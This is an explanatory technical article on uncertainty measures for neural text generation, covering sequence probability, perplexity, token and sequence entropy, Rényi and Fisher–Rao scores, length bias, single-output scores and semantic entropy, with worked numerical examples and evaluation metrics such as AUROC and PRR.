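# Information-based, density-based and ensemble-based uncertainty measures for neural text generation

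## What an uncertainty score for generated text measures

Uncertainty estimation for text generation assigns a number to a text produced by a language model. A high number is meant as a warning not to rely on the text. These models translate, summarize, transcribe speech and answer questions, and their output tends to read fluently whether or not it is right. A model already computes many probabilities to generate a text, and most uncertainty measures reuse them.

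Uncertainty scores are mainly used for *selective generation*, in which a system shows an output only when its score is low enough and otherwise abstains. To abstain, the system may hide the text or switch off a summarization feature, as Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of uncertainty measures, mentions another option, passing the input to a person or a stronger model.

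### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An *autoregressive* model produces them one at a time: given the input x and the tokens it has already produced, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y of L tokens is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

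Typical large language models calculate the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A three-token answer with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has a sequence probability of 0.36. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) develops a theory of uncertainty for sequences using translation and speech-recognition systems that factorize text in the same way.

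The network computes *hidden states*, one vector of numbers per token at each layer, then converts the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. Hidden states therefore hold information about the input that the probabilities may not show, and some uncertainty measures are computed directly from them.

The text a model generates depends on how tokens are chosen as well as on their probabilities. One method, *sampling*, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different outputs. Another, *beam search*, keeps the few most probable partial texts at every step and extends them all. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Always taking the most probable next token produces a text that starts with A and has probability 0.30. A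 beam search that keeps two partial texts also extends B and finds the text with probability 0.36.

Neither procedure examines more than a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Malinin and Gales's translation models choose among 40,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹² possible outputs of twenty tokens. Any quantity that depends on all possible outputs must therefore be approximated from a handful of them.

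### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the expected negative log-probability, H(P) = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. At 0.5 and 0.5 it would be 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes, and if one token had all the probability it would be zero.

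*KL divergence* compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average, under the distribution P, of the log of the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q give, or KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero only when the distributions are identical. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the result depends on which distribution is used for the average. This matters when several models disagree about a text.

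### What the measures need

A *white-box* measure needs token probabilities, hidden states or the model's weights as well as the generated text. A *black-box* measure needs only the text, so it works with commercial services that return nothing else. The table groups the measures by what they are computed from and includes *LM-Polygraph*'s ratings of the computing resources each one needs.

| Family | Raw material | Access needed | Training data needed | Computing time | Memory |
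|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Probabilities along one output, or the full distribution at each step | Token probabilities | No | Low for most | Low |
| Sampled outputs | Variation among several outputs for the same input | Token probabilities, or text alone in black-box versions | No | High | Low |
| Ensembles | Disagreement among several models of the same task | Token probabilities from every model | Yes | High | High |
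| Density in hidden states | Distance from the hidden states of training examples | Hidden states | Yes | Low | Low |

"Training data" means different things in the last two rows. A plain ensemble needs enough data to train each member, while a density measure needs only a sample to model what familiar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for summarization and 100,000 for translation. The computation that ensembles require is a more serious obstacle than the data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, judge that classical ensembles of large language models are more theoretical than practical, although variants that need less computation exist.

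Some measures not in the table use the model's attention weights, and others ask the model in a follow-up question whether its answer was correct.

### Wrong, unfamiliar, or open to several answers

People want at least three different things from an uncertainty score, and often call them by the same name. They may want to know whether an output is wrong, whether an input is unlike the data on which the model learned its task (an *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, input), or whether the task allows many good answers.

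The familiarity of an input, the quality of the output and the probability the model assigns to that output can vary separately. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to English-to-German translation models, which copied the French into the output with high probability, even though the input was very unfamiliar and the output useless. Ren and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a summarizer trained on BBC articles sometimes returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary of a CNN article. But they also argue that refusing every article from another publisher would be too cautious, since a model can do well on inputs somewhat unlike its training data. A model can also get a date wrong when answering an ordinary question.

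Entropy also depends on how many good answers there are. A recording of speech has more or less one correct transcription, but a sentence has many good translations, and a model that has learned this will divide its probability among them. This raises its entropy without making an error more likely.

Statisticians have long distinguished data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, a distinction that is useful here although it does not correspond neatly to the three questions. *Data uncertainty*, also called aleatoric, comes from the task itself and remains however much training data is added, as when several translations are valid or a recording is too noisy to tell which word the speaker used. *Knowledge uncertainty*, also called epistemic, comes from what the model has not learned. More training data of the right kind would reduce it, so it is the natural kind to measure when checking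 whether an input is unfamiliar.

Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as error. Data uncertainty, for example, can come from a noisy recording, which causes mistakes, or from a sentence having many valid translations, which does not. Huang and colleagues write that there is no consensus on whether machine learning should strictly separate the two kinds. The separation is also hard to check for large language models, because their training data are either unknown or too vast to search for a given fact. Huang and colleagues cite a count in which about 62 percent of existing work estimates total uncertainty without trying to separate the two kinds. Ensembles are one way to separate them.

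### A property of the question or of the answer

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that uncertainty in language generation has no universally accepted formal definition. They treat it as a property of the query x, computed from the whole distribution over possible responses regardless of which one the model gives. Many common scores don't fit this definition. The probability of the generated response, for example, applies to one response to one query, and Agnimo and colleagues class such scores as proxies for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving "uncertainty" for the distribution and "confidence" for a particular output. Other authors use the two words interchangeably.

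The two-token distribution above shows the difference. Its entropy is 0.33 whichever token comes out, but a system that samples will produce the unlikely token one time in ten. The probability of the output is then 0.1, which is a reason for caution that the entropy doesn't reflect. Malinin and Gales relate entropy to the chance of a mistake at this position, and the probability of the chosen token to the chance that this particular token is the mistake. A response-level score is therefore closer to what someone needs when deciding whether to trust the answer on the screen, while only a query-level score makes sense for deciding whether to put a question to the model at all.

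### How researchers judge a score

No dataset includes the true uncertainty of each item. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this is why researchers usually evaluate a score indirectly, by testing whether it is useful for something. Five invented outputs, ordered from least to most uncertain, are enough to illustrate the usual tests.

| Output | Uncertainty score | Correct? |
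|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | no |
| D | 0.5 | yes |
| E | 0.9 | no |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive cases are the wrong outputs, C and E. Pairing each with each of the three correct outputs gives six pairs. E scores above all three correct outputs, and C scores above A and B but below D. The wrong output therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

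Ren and colleagues also compute AUROC with unfamiliar inputs, rather than errors, as the positives and familiar inputs as the negatives. A score can do very well on this test and badly at detecting errors, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows what the score was meant to detect.

A *rejection curve* matches selective generation more closely. It shows the average quality of the remaining outputs as the most uncertain ones are removed one at a time. A perfect ranking would remove both wrong outputs first, while random rejection leaves the average unchanged in expectation.

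| Outputs rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct, by the score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share correct, perfect ranking | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share correct, random (expected) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The curve dips at two rejections because the score rejects D, which was correct, before C. The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) is the area between the score's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random line. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in multi-agent reasoning, calculates areas by joining the points with straight lines and stopping at the last one. Here, that method gives areas under the curves of 0.643 for the score, 0.710 for the perfect ranking and 0.480 for random rejection, so the PRR is 0.163 / 0.230, or 0.71. A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means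 no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than random rejection.

This measure has two versions. Malinin and Gales replace rejected outputs with correct ones instead of discarding them, as if a human had stepped in, and track the error over the full set. Under random rejection, the error then falls steadily to zero. On the same five outputs, their version yields 0.67 instead of 0.71. With right-or-wrong labels and no ties, it equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it adds no information in that case. PRR is more useful when quality comes in degrees, as with translations and summaries, because AUROC then requires a cut-off between good and bad. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers have set this cut-off quite arbitrarily, which makes results hard to compare.

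PRR still inherits the faults of the quality metric it uses. Metrics that count shared words can give a high mark to an answer that differs from the reference by a single "not". They can also give a low mark to a good translation that uses different words, and PRR then penalizes an uncertainty score for correctly rating that translation as reliable. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) studied systems that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. They found that the choice of quality metric changed which systems seemed to have the more reliable uncertainty scores.

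### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score in the example by a thousand changes neither. *Calibration* is the further requirement that stated confidence match accuracy, so that about 80 percent of outputs with a stated confidence of 80 percent are correct.

A score can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated. For example, an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of 0.12, but that doesn't mean it has a 12 percent chance of being right. A calibrated score can also fail to rank outputs. If a system is right 60 percent of the time and reports "60 percent" for every output, it is calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which outputs to withhold.

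Ranking errors are harder to correct afterwards. Vashurin and colleagues use held-out examples of known quality to fit a curve that converts a raw score into an expected quality. The curve is monotonic, so it preserves the order of the outputs and cannot correct a pair that the score ranked the wrong way round. Their simpler alternative sorts the scores into bins and reports the average quality in each, which can change the order.

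Selective generation depends mostly on how the score ranks outputs, but someone must still choose a single threshold for the deployed system, whereas PRR averages over all possible thresholds. *CUSP* therefore warns that the area under a rejection curve, computed offline, does not by itself show that an abstention policy works in use.

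## The probability of an answer and the entropy of the distribution

The cheapest uncertainty score is the sequence probability, which is a by-product of generation. Programs usually work with its negative logarithm instead, because a product of several hundred probabilities soon becomes too small to store accurately:

−ln P(y | x) = −Σ ln P(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x)

The sum runs over the L tokens of the output, and a high value means that the model gave its own answer a low probability. Many papers call this score *maximum sequence probability*, or MSP. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that the term strictly applies only to the most probable output, which takes a search to find. In practice, people apply the formula to whatever output they have.

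### Length and perplexity

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most one, so it cannot rise as the answer grows. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has probability 0.59 and an answer of fifty tokens has probability 0.005. A threshold that accepts the shorter answer will probably reject the longer one, although the model gave every token the same probability.

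The usual repair is *length normalization*, which divides the negative log-probability by the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.105. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) ln P(y | x))

Perplexity is 1.11 for both answers. A perplexity of 4 would mean that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some papers use "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability itself, without the exponential, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

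Normalization also hides uncertainty that is confined to a small part of a text, as when a model writes a paragraph about a scientist and is sure of every token except the year of birth.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, all at 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 50 tokens, all at 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 5 tokens, four at 0.99 and one at 0.01 | 0.010 | 2.53 | 0.01 |
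| 50 tokens, 49 at 0.99 and one at 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

The same doubtful year raises the perplexity of a five-token answer to 2.53 but barely affects that of a fifty-token one. Sequence probability doesn't reveal the problem in the fifty-token answer either, because its value of 0.006 is almost the same as the 0.005 of a long answer with no weak point. The lowest token probability does identify the year, but it also depends on length, because a longer answer has more places where the model might be unsure. A rare but correct synonym can also lower it as much as a wrong date does.

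### Token entropy

The scores so far use one number per position, the probability of the token that the model wrote. *Token entropy* uses the whole distribution at that position, including all the tokens that the model could have written instead. *Mean token entropy* averages it over the output:

MTE = (1/L) Σ H(P(· | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x))

*Maximum token entropy* is the highest entropy at any position in the answer. If a fifty-token answer has an entropy of 0.05 at 49 positions and 2.5 at the remaining one, the mean is 0.10 and the maximum is 2.5. Like perplexity, the mean dilutes the effect of a single high-entropy position, which the maximum preserves.

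Two next-token distributions can give the chosen token the same probability but have very different entropies. Suppose a model generates a token to which it gave probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If fifty other tokens share it equally, at 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 nats. The chosen token's negative log-probability is 0.69 nats in both cases.

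Whether the answer's probability or the distribution's entropy is the better warning sign depends on what the alternatives are. An entropy of 0.69 understates the problem if the only alternative is the opposite answer. Entropy can also be high because there are fifty alternatives, all of them harmless ways to continue a sentence.

Malinin and Gales compared entropy with the chosen token's log-probability on speech recognition, where individual tokens can be labelled right or wrong against a transcription. They computed both measures from the averaged predictions of several models and evaluated how well each detected wrong tokens, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score the share of tokens that are wrong. On clean recordings, where 3.8 percent of tokens were wrong, entropy scored 34.7 percent and log-probability 36.3 percent. On recordings of meetings,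 where 41.2 percent were wrong, they scored 71.7 and 74.6 percent. Log-probability was slightly better on both, but speech recognition is a task with few legitimate alternative outputs.

Both numbers also depend on the text already written. Malinin and Gales note that token-level scores depend more on the input at the start of an output and more on the preceding tokens towards its end. A model that has written the first half of a wrong surname may therefore assign the second half a probability close to 1. Averaging over tokens then counts that high probability as evidence for the answer.

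### Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores

Ordinary entropy is one member of a family. The *Rényi entropy* of order α is

H_α(p) = (1 / (1 − α)) ln Σ p_i^α

where α is a positive number other than 1. As α approaches 1 the formula turns into ordinary entropy. Small values of α give weight to the many improbable tokens, and large values give weight to the most probable one. The two distributions of the last example show how much this choice can matter.

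| Order α | One rival at 0.5 | Fifty rivals at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.48 |
| 1 (ordinary entropy) | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Infinity | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As α approaches infinity, the Rényi entropy approaches the negative log-probability of the most probable token. When the model generates that token, the chosen-token score and the entropy score are therefore both Rényi entropies, the first with infinite α and the second with α = 1.

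Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, arrive at the same family from a different direction. They want to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they measure how far each token distribution lies from the uniform distribution u, which gives every one of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. Their first distance is the *Rényi divergence*, which includes KL divergence as the case where α approaches 1. Against the uniform distribution it simplifies:

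D_α(p‖u) = (1 / (α − 1)) ln Σ p_i^α V^(α−1) = ln V − H_α(p)

So the divergence is a constant minus the Rényi entropy. Its average over an output's tokens therefore ranks outputs in the reverse order of mean Rényi entropy.

Their second distance is the *Fisher–Rao distance*, the length of the shortest path between two distributions on a curved surface on which every point is a distribution:

FR(p, u) = (2/π) arccos Σ √(p_i / V)

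It is 0 when p is uniform and close to 1 when one token holds all the probability (0.997 for a vocabulary of 40,000). It contains the same sum as the Rényi divergence of order 0.5, so the two measures rank distributions identically at any single position. They can disagree only after they are averaged over an output.

A large distance from the uniform distribution means that the model's distribution is peaked, so the distance needs a minus sign to serve as an uncertainty score. The rule stated by Darrin and colleagues flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Applied literally to this distance, it would flag the inputs on which the model is most sure.

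A second version of their method replaces the uniform distribution with averages from training examples. For each of a set of training inputs, it averages the token distributions over the model's output and stores the result. It then does the same for a new input and scores it by the distance to the nearest stored average. In this version, a high score means that the input looks unusual. Darrin and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 80 percent of familiar inputs pass. They call the setting black-box because the method needs no hidden states, although it does need the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step. Their experiments also showed that a detector of unfamiliar inputs may discard inputs that the model handles well and keep others that it handles badly.

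### The entropy of whole outputs

Token entropies are calculated along a single output. *Sequence entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over all complete outputs, −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x), so it is a property of the question rather than of any one answer. Summing over all outputs is infeasible, so the usual approach is a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws S outputs at random from the model and averages −ln P(y | x) over them.

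The first estimate follows directly from the definition. Entropy is the expected value of −ln P(y | x), so the average of that quantity over the samples approximates it:

Ĥ₁ = (1/S) Σ_s −ln P(y^(s) | x)

The second estimate uses the chain rule of entropy. The negative log-probability of an output is a sum of one term per token. Hold the first l − 1 tokens fixed and average the next term over everything that the model might write there, and the result is the token entropy at that position. The entropy of whole outputs therefore equals the expected sum of token entropies along an output:

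Ĥ₂ = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_l H(P(· | y₁^(s), …, y_{l−1}^(s), x))

Both estimates approach the true sequence entropy as the number of samples grows, but they behave differently with few samples. In the two-token example from the previous section, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If each has two possible continuations, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 after A and 0.9 and 0.1 after B, the true entropy is 1.22.

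| Sampled output | Probability | Estimate from its log-probability | Estimate from token entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| B, first continuation | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| B, second continuation | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.00 |

The first estimate is far off whenever the rare last output is sampled, whereas the second has already averaged over that output. With one sample, the standard deviation is 0.42 for the first estimate and 0.18 for the second. With ten samples, these fall to 0.13 and 0.06.

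The second estimate can vary more between samples than the first. If a model has four equally probable outputs, one starting with A and three starting with B, every output has a log-probability of −1.39, so the first estimate is exactly right from a single sample. The second gives 0.56 if the sample starts with A and 1.66 if it starts with B. Malinin and Gales, who set out both estimates for ensembles, claim only that the second may be more stable with few samples. They add that the first is more sensitive to the particular outputs sampled, which can be an advantage when the output being judged is among them. The second also needs the full distribution at each step, whereas the first needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

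Both estimates assume that the samples come from the model's own distribution. Many systems sample at a lower *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The average must then weight each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered sampling. These weights can be very large for outputs that the altered sampling rarely produces, which makes the estimate noisier.

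Malinin and Gales also divide each sample's contribution by the sample's own length, to make long and short outputs comparable. This changes what the average estimates. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a question in one token or in ten, and the rest of the long answer is certain after its first token. Each output has probability 0.5, so the sequence entropy is 0.69. Dividing each negative log-probability by its output's length gives 0.69 for the short answer and 0.07 for the long one, for an average of 0.38. Dividing the entropy by the average length of 5.5 tokens would give 0.13. The 0.38 is therefore neither the entropy of the outputs nor the entropy per token, and it would change if the model worded the long answer more briefly.

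The reason is that length-normalized probabilities do not form a distribution. In the example they are 0.5 and 0.93, which add up to more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) makes the same point about its own score, which combines the probabilities of sampled answers with how much their meanings vary. With normalized probabilities the estimate remains well-behaved, but it can no longer be interpreted as a form of entropy, because the model doesn't sample answers with those probabilities. On questions about images with short answers, normalization made little difference to performance, and the effect was not consistently positive or negative.

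### Length bias after normalization

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing by length removes the effect of length. They drew 2,000 random examples from each of several datasets, generated outputs, and fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. The table shows some of their slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, on normalized scales. The last row gives the slope of output quality, which they measured with COMET for translation, AlignScore for summaries and accuracy for mathematics.

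| | German–English translation | News summaries (XSum) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | +0.445 | +0.142 | +0.418 |
| Perplexity | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Output quality | −0.027 | +0.062 | −0.277 |

The unnormalized score rises with length, as expected. The two normalized scores fall, so they make long outputs look safer than short ones. A simple model reproduces both trends. Suppose an answer of L tokens contains a fixed amount of doubt a, from a few hard choices such as a name or a number, plus a small amount b for every token. Its negative log-probability is a + bL, which rises with length, and its average per token is b + a/L, which falls. With a = 2 and b = 0.05, going from five tokens to fifty doubles the total from 2.25 to 4.5 and cuts the average from 0.45 to 0.09.

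If an uncertainty score changes with answer length, that is a fault only if quality doesn't change correspondingly. Translation quality hardly depends on length, because the source sentence largely determines how long the translation is. In school mathematics, harder problems need longer solutions and the model gets more of them wrong, so an uncertainty score should rise with length, but perplexity falls.

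*TokUR* (2025), a study of token-level uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, found that on three mathematics datasets, normalizing the log-likelihood by length consistently lowered its AUROC for detecting wrong solutions. A baseline that ignored probabilities and rated shorter solutions as more reliable was competitive with the uncertainty scores.

Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that needs no change to the model. It fits the line û = αL + β, where L is output length, to uncertainty scores on a set of example outputs, then subtracts the line's prediction from each new score. The result measures how uncertain an output is for its length. Where quality itself depends on length, a second line, fitted to examples of known quality, restores that part of the trend. The gains depended on each score's original length trend. On translation, where any length trend is spurious, the correction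 raised the PRR of the unnormalized score by 0.09 on average under COMET. In mathematics, it did not improve the PRR of that score, whose trend already ran in the right direction, but it raised the PRR of perplexity by 0.09.

The correction assumes linear trends and a stable relationship between length and quality. Using it on a mixture of tasks would require knowing which relationship applies to each input. For a single well-understood task, it requires few resources, and the version for translation needs no quality labels.

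### One output instead of many

Sampling ten outputs takes about ten times as much computation as producing one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that the extra outputs are unnecessary in principle, and that the probability of the single most likely output is as legitimate a measure of uncertainty as entropy. *LM-Polygraph* had already included that probability as a baseline, without a theoretical justification.

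Their argument starts from *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster can do no better in expectation than to report the true probabilities. Any such rule yields a measure of uncertainty: the penalty that a model should expect if the outcomes come from its own distribution. With a penalty of −ln P(y | x), the expected penalty is the sequence entropy. Aichberger and colleagues substitute the *zero-one* penalty, which is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most probable output y* and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

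1 − P(y* | x)

and −ln P(y* | x) ranks inputs in the same order. This second quantity is the Rényi entropy of infinite order, applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens. It can never exceed the sequence entropy, because entropy is an average of −ln P over outputs and y* has the smallest value of all.

Finding y* exactly is still infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues use the output of *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. They call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. It is the negative log-probability from the start of this section, computed for the greedy output without dividing by its length.

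They also argue that P(y*) is easier to estimate than entropy. Let P_ε be the total probability of all outputs whose log-probability lies within ε of the maximum. If the samples come from the model's own distribution, the best of N samples is this close with probability at least 1 − δ when

N ≥ (1 / P_ε) ln(1/δ)

For entropy, their bound is

N ≥ ((b − a)² / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities that any output can have. Suppose that near-best outputs hold 30 percent of the probability and that log-probabilities span 20 nats. For a confidence of 95 percent, ten samples are enough to find a near-best output. Estimating the entropy to within 0.5 takes about 2,950 by this bound. But the comparison flatters the single output somewhat. The entropy bound covers the worst case, and ordinary distributions need far fewer samples. The first bound also gets worse with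 length. If the best fifty-token answer has probability 0.005 and nothing else comes close to it, random sampling needs about 600 attempts to hit it.

Greedy decoding avoids random sampling, but neither bound covers how well it performs. The evidence for it comes from simulations with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and outputs of two to four tokens, small enough to check every possible output. In one set of simulations, greedy decoding found the most probable output in every setting but one. In the example with A and B, it misses the most probable output, and the score is 1.20 instead of 1.02. This error is small, but a long output has many more steps at which greedy decoding can make such a mistake.

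The main experiment tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions, questions from Google searches and elementary mathematics problems. Each model answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. G-NLL used one greedy output, while the competing scores used ten sampled outputs and a temperature tuned on held-out data. Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721 for telling correct from incorrect answers, compared with 0.677 for sequence entropy, 0.689 for its length-normalized version, and 0.707 for the best entropy measure that groups answers by meaning.

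G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. It came first in 10 of the 12 with short phrases and 3 of the 6 with full sentences. Every score was weak on full sentences, where G-NLL's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, not far above guessing. The result is therefore strongest for answers that contain little besides the fact in question. The probability of a full sentence also depends on its phrasing.

A further test on the trivia questions supports the condition about decoding. The score performed clearly worse when computed from a randomly sampled output than from the greedy output, and beam search improved on greedy decoding only slightly. If a system shows the user a sampled answer, G-NLL still scores the greedy answer, which may be different.

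One objection to the single-output score is that the theory permits it but does not select it, since Aichberger and colleagues accept that any proper scoring rule could yield a usable measure. Another is that the zero-one rule is undemanding. A forecast gets the lowest expected penalty as long as its top output is the right one, however badly it spreads the rest of the probability. If the top answer has probability 0.5, the score is the same whether there is one strong rival answer or fifty weak ones. That difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to show the top answer, but it might matter to someone deciding whether to ask the user for clarification.

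The score also doesn't account for meaning, so a model that divides its probability among different wordings of one correct answer looks unsure. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version that uses the most probable meaning instead, but estimating it requires generating many outputs, which loses the saving in computation.

Aichberger and colleagues' score is also limited to data uncertainty, which they take from a single model's distribution. They leave out knowledge uncertainty because they consider it too hard to estimate. Like the sequence entropy of one model, their score therefore does not detect when a model has learned something false and repeats it with confidence.

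Other evidence bears most directly on the choice not to normalize by length. The formal argument applies to comparisons between outputs of one fixed length, but a deployed system that uses a threshold has to compare answers of different lengths to different questions. This is a problem for translations, though hardly for short answers to trivia questions.

### Evidence from translation

Some early tests of these scores used machine translation. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the use of length-normalized log-probability and mean token entropy as uncertainty scores to 2020 work by Fomicheva and colleagues on judging translations without reference texts or human labels. Malinin and Gales compared the two scores on a larger scale that same year. They trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs, averaged the models' predictions, and ranked about 3,000 translated news sentences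 by each score. They measured quality with sentence-level BLEU, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

In translation, the average log-probability of the chosen tokens had a much higher PRR than mean token entropy, at 0.46 against 0.28 for English to German and 0.39 against 0.26 for English to French. On clean speech recordings the gap was much smaller, at 0.66 against 0.61. Malinin and Gales attribute the difference to the many valid translations of a sentence, which raise mean token entropy whether or not the model's translation is good.

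Newer results with general language models reverse this ranking. Vashurin and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on eight datasets for translation into English and measured quality with neural metrics. The translation columns below show the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the eight datasets, with COMET as the metric. The last two columns show the same model's results on summarization and school mathematics, before any correction for length.

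| PRR of the score | Translation | Translation, length-corrected | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Sequence entropy from samples | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Same, each sample divided by its length | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

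Mean token entropy beats perplexity on all eight datasets for this model. For Gemma 2 9B the two perform almost equally, and for EuroLLM 9B entropy does better on seven. The older and newer studies differ in too many ways to say what caused the reversal. One possible cause is the quality metric. BLEU penalizes unusual but correct wording, which also has a low probability, so BLEU scores and probabilities tend to drop together. A neural metric may not penalize such wording. The newer study also used single models instead of an averaged ensemble, and general-purpose models instead of translation models.

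In the same table, the negative log-probability of one output does better than sequence entropy from samples on translation and summaries, and on summaries the sampled score is hardly better than rejecting at random. This agrees with Aichberger and colleagues' case for using a single output, but the table gives less support to their advice not to normalize. On the Finnish–English dataset, the unnormalized score has a PRR of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for perplexity. Correcting the unnormalized score for length raises its PRR to 0.47, so most of its deficit there came from length. However, the unnormalized score leads on three datasets with Russian or German as the source language, by at least 0.08 on two of them, so normalizing is not always the safer choice even within one task.

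## Removing uncertainty that has no bearing on correctness

A model can give an answer a low probability for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. It may split probability between two phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", or between two facts it could mention next, such as a painter's degree and her birthplace. A stock phrase can also get a high probability whatever the input, because it is common in many kinds of text. Sequence probability and entropy combine these effects with uncertainty about the facts. Researchers have tried to separate them by comparing several sampled answers or by looking at what else the model could have written at each position.

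### Entropy over meanings

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over meanings rather than over strings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sample several answers, group the ones that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities in each group before computing the entropy.

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), where P(c | x) = Σ P(y | x) over the answers y in c

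They illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 (both wordings) |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning and both entropies would be 0.94.

In practice a system can use only the meanings that appear in its samples, and the estimate depends on how it averages over them. Kuhn and colleagues take the mean of −ln P(c | x) over the distinct meanings found, counting each meaning once. They call this estimate unbiased, but in the example it comes to 1.20 once both meanings have appeared, above the maximum possible entropy for two outcomes, 0.69. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) rescales the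 probabilities of the meanings to sum to one and weights each meaning by its share, which gives 0.33 again. The paper also describes a *discrete* version that ignores the token probabilities and counts samples, so it works with models that return only text. If nine answers out of ten mean Paris, this version also gives 0.33.

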